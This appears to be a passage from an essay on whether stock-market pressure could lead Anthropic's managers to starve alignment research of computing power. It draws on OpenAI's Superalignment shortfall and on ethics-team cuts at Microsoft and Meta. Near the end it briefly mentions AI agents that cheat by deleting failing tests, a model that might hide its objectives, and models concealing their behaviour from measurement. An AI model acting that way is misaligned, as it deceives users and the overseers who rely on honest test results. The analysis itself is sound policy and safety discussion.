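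A company can move computing power from alignment research to serving customers without a budget cut. The alignment team can keep all its staff and still wait three weeks for an experiment that used to start in three days. In the accounts, the cost of that computing power moves from research to serving customers, and total spending doesn't change. Under Roychowdhury's method, this would in principle count as a sign of manipulation, but $75 million is only about 1% of the estimated research computing bill, far too little to notice from outside.

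Managers could raise revenue by taking computing power from any researchers, and work on making models more capable uses much more of it than alignment research does. But managers have a strong reason to protect that work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as describing a plan in which AI increasingly improves AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Alignment research is easier to cut if its results aren't needed for the next model.

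Managers may also move computing power from alignment research to training a more capable model. This is a bet on future profit rather than managerial myopia, because it neither lowers current costs nor raises current revenue. A company whose managers and shareholders are perfectly patient could still underfund alignment research in this way, and changing its earnings targets would not prevent it.

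### What investors can see

Alignment research is the kind of hard-to-see investment that Stein expected managers to sacrifice. Even if Anthropic published a budget figure for it, investors would find the results hard to judge, because a team that finds no dangerous behaviour may have a safe model or poor tests.

Published research gives outsiders a rough indication of how much a company spends on alignment research. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* estimates the share of each company's publications that concern safety, using an AI model to sort them by title. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because adding a paper to an index differs from posting on the front page of a company's website. Counting titles also gives a small experiment as much weight as one that used $10 million of computing power. And a company could keep publishing earlier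 work for months after cutting back on new research.

Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. These outside evaluators might notice if alignment work slowed down, but investors would learn of it only if the evaluators included it in their published reports.

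Alignment researchers may be the most effective check on cuts to alignment spending. Many took the job because they worry about the risks of AI, and they can find work elsewhere. If a company cuts their resources severely, some may leave and explain why in public, which would make the cut visible. Maintenance of machine guards has no such group to defend it, although unions may play a similar role in workplace safety.

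### Anthropic's duty to the public and its trust

Anthropic has legal protections that few companies in the earlier studies had. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A board that protected alignment research at the expense of the current quarter's profit would therefore have a good legal defence.

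But a board that did the opposite might have one too, because the law doesn't fix how much weight each interest should get. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* accepts that the legal form alone isn't enough, because that form lets directors consider the public but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public.

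Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so outside shareholders can't take over the company or dismiss its managers.

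This should make Anthropic's managers less afraid of being dismissed after a disappointing quarter, at least while the founders and trustees support them. Fear of dismissal seemed to matter in Bernstein's study of listing and is central to Degeorge and colleagues' explanation of thresholds.

The voting rules do less to protect managers from pressure over the share price. Managers who plan to sell shares have the incentive Stein described, whoever elects the board. Anthropic's employees also hold shares, so a falling price makes it harder to keep them. The company will probably have to raise more money too. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about a sixth of what it has committed to spend.

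The trust may also have less power, or less interest in alignment, than its name suggests. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He also thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, to make the company sound normal. If he is right, investors who relied on it when buying shares could be unpleasantly surprised if the company later gives up a lot of profit.

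Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's duty to the public could lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Those who buy anyway may be more tolerant of spending on safety. This would make Anthropic's owners more patient than a typical company's, as long as the original buyers keep their shares.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

The best-known shortfall in alignment funding happened at OpenAI, which had no quarterly earnings target. In July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, but the team lasted less than a year.

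Jan Leike, who led it with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that August that about 16 people there still worked on the long-term risks of advanced AI, down from about 30.

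Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have been worth less than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, not 20% of what it had later. Josh You finds that OpenAI's spending on computing has grown about threefold a year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been under 7% of the total a year later and about 2% the year after that. The wording also left open whether the team would get its share evenly over time or mostly towards the end, so OpenAI could have argued in 2024 that it still had three years to deliver.

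OpenAI didn't publish quarterly earnings and had no analyst consensus forecast to miss, so an earnings target can't explain the shortfall. Demand for its products is a more likely cause. ChatGPT had become popular only months before the promise, and computing power was scarce throughout the industry. OpenAI was also competing with Google and Anthropic to train better models, which has more to do with future profit than with the current quarter.

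A private company can still care about its current value. While the team was asking for computing power, OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion. Edmans and colleagues' vesting results suggest that such sales can affect investment, but there is no direct evidence that this one influenced how OpenAI divided its computing power. The private companies in Graham and colleagues' survey also show that pressure doesn't come only from the stock market.

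OpenAI's experience suggests that strong demand and competition can reduce an alignment team's computing power without pressure from the stock market. This makes it harder to blame earnings targets for shortfalls at listed companies. If Anthropic's alignment team receives less computing power in 2027, people will probably attribute it to the stock market, though demand and competition could also be the cause.

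### Teams that listed companies cut

Microsoft and Meta had earnings targets when they broke up teams responsible for the safe or fair use of AI. Most of these teams worked on problems in current products, such as bias, rather than on alignment. Among large listed AI companies, these cases are still the nearest comparison to a cut in alignment research.

In March 2023 Microsoft dismissed the last members of its ethics and society team. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people at its largest in 2020, and that a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets its rules for AI, and said it was investing more in responsible AI overall.

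The saving was far too small to affect Microsoft's earnings. Seven employees at $500,000 a year cost $3.5 million in total. Microsoft had about 7.5 billion shares, so a cent a share was worth about $75 million, more than 20 times as much. The company beat the analysts' forecast for that quarter by about 22 cents a share. The round of 10,000 layoffs that included these seven people could well have affected earnings, but Microsoft would not have needed to cut this team to reach a forecast.

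Platformer's report suggests a different motive. In a recorded meeting about the earlier reorganisation, a senior manager told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. A team that asks whether a product is ready can delay its launch, and launching a month earlier could bring in far more revenue than the team's salaries cost.

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. According to The Information, a technology news site, most of the team moved to the group building generative AI products and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta was still paying them, so the change saved little. Meta had also recently beaten analysts' forecasts by 76 cents a share, so it was far from the threshold at which managers in the earlier studies were tempted to cut research.

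The move may have been a sensible way to put specialists closer to the products, but it could also have weakened their independence or left them less time for safety. Company accounts can't show which of these happened, because their pay would have been counted as research and development both before and after.

Investors may have influenced both decisions less directly. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter publicly urged Meta to cut its staff costs by at least a fifth, and Meta began large layoffs the next month. This kind of pressure makes managers justify every team, whether or not earnings are close to a forecast. Private companies can face it too. Twitter dismissed nearly all of its AI ethics team in November 2022, days after Elon Musk had taken the company private using billions of dollars of debt.

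The managers in these cases seem more likely to have wanted to launch products sooner or reduce costs everywhere, and to have thought these teams contributed little to revenue. None of the cases looks like a company cutting a team to narrowly meet an earnings target.

### Which alignment work is most exposed

Some alignment research pays for itself quickly. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to align AI systems. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. When OpenAI applied the technique to GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had not been trained this way. The technique made ChatGPT much more useful, so no company that sells a chatbot would save money by abandoning it.

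The same is true of research on AI agents that cheat at tasks or ignore instructions. A customer who pays for an agent to fix software will be annoyed if it deletes the failing tests instead. A company that reduces such behaviour can sell more, perhaps within months, so this work resembles ordinary product development more than hidden investment.

Safety rules that a company applies before releasing a model also protect some of the work. If the company can't release a model until researchers finish certain tests, cutting those researchers delays revenue. According to Rijo, Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, which would trigger additional safety requirements. However, a company in a hurry has a reason to keep the tests short, and it can usually rewrite rules it set for itself.

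Work on rare or distant harms has much less protection. For example, customers won't notice this quarter if a company postpones a study of whether a future model would hide its objectives until it could act on them. They may never notice if the danger turns out not to exist, and if it does exist, other people could suffer most of the harm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so the best prevention budget for its shareholders, even patient ones, is smaller than the best one for society, as with the wider benefits of research in Terry's model.

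Managers who care about Anthropic's long-run value still have some selfish reason to fund work on distant harms. The company's reputation for safety helps it recruit staff and win customers, and a serious incident at any AI company could bring strict regulation on all of them. But Thomas and colleagues' results on pollution suggest that a good reputation doesn't reliably restrain managers under pressure.

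Long-term research is also becoming easier to postpone. Anthropic said in its prospectus that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research. A company that wants less research from people has to dismiss them or move them to other jobs, and their colleagues will notice. If AI agents do the research, the company can run fewer of them in the last month of a quarter and more in the next quarter. It may also be harder to tell whether the missing work mattered if, as Anthropic warns in the same document, its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline as they get better at concealing their behaviour.
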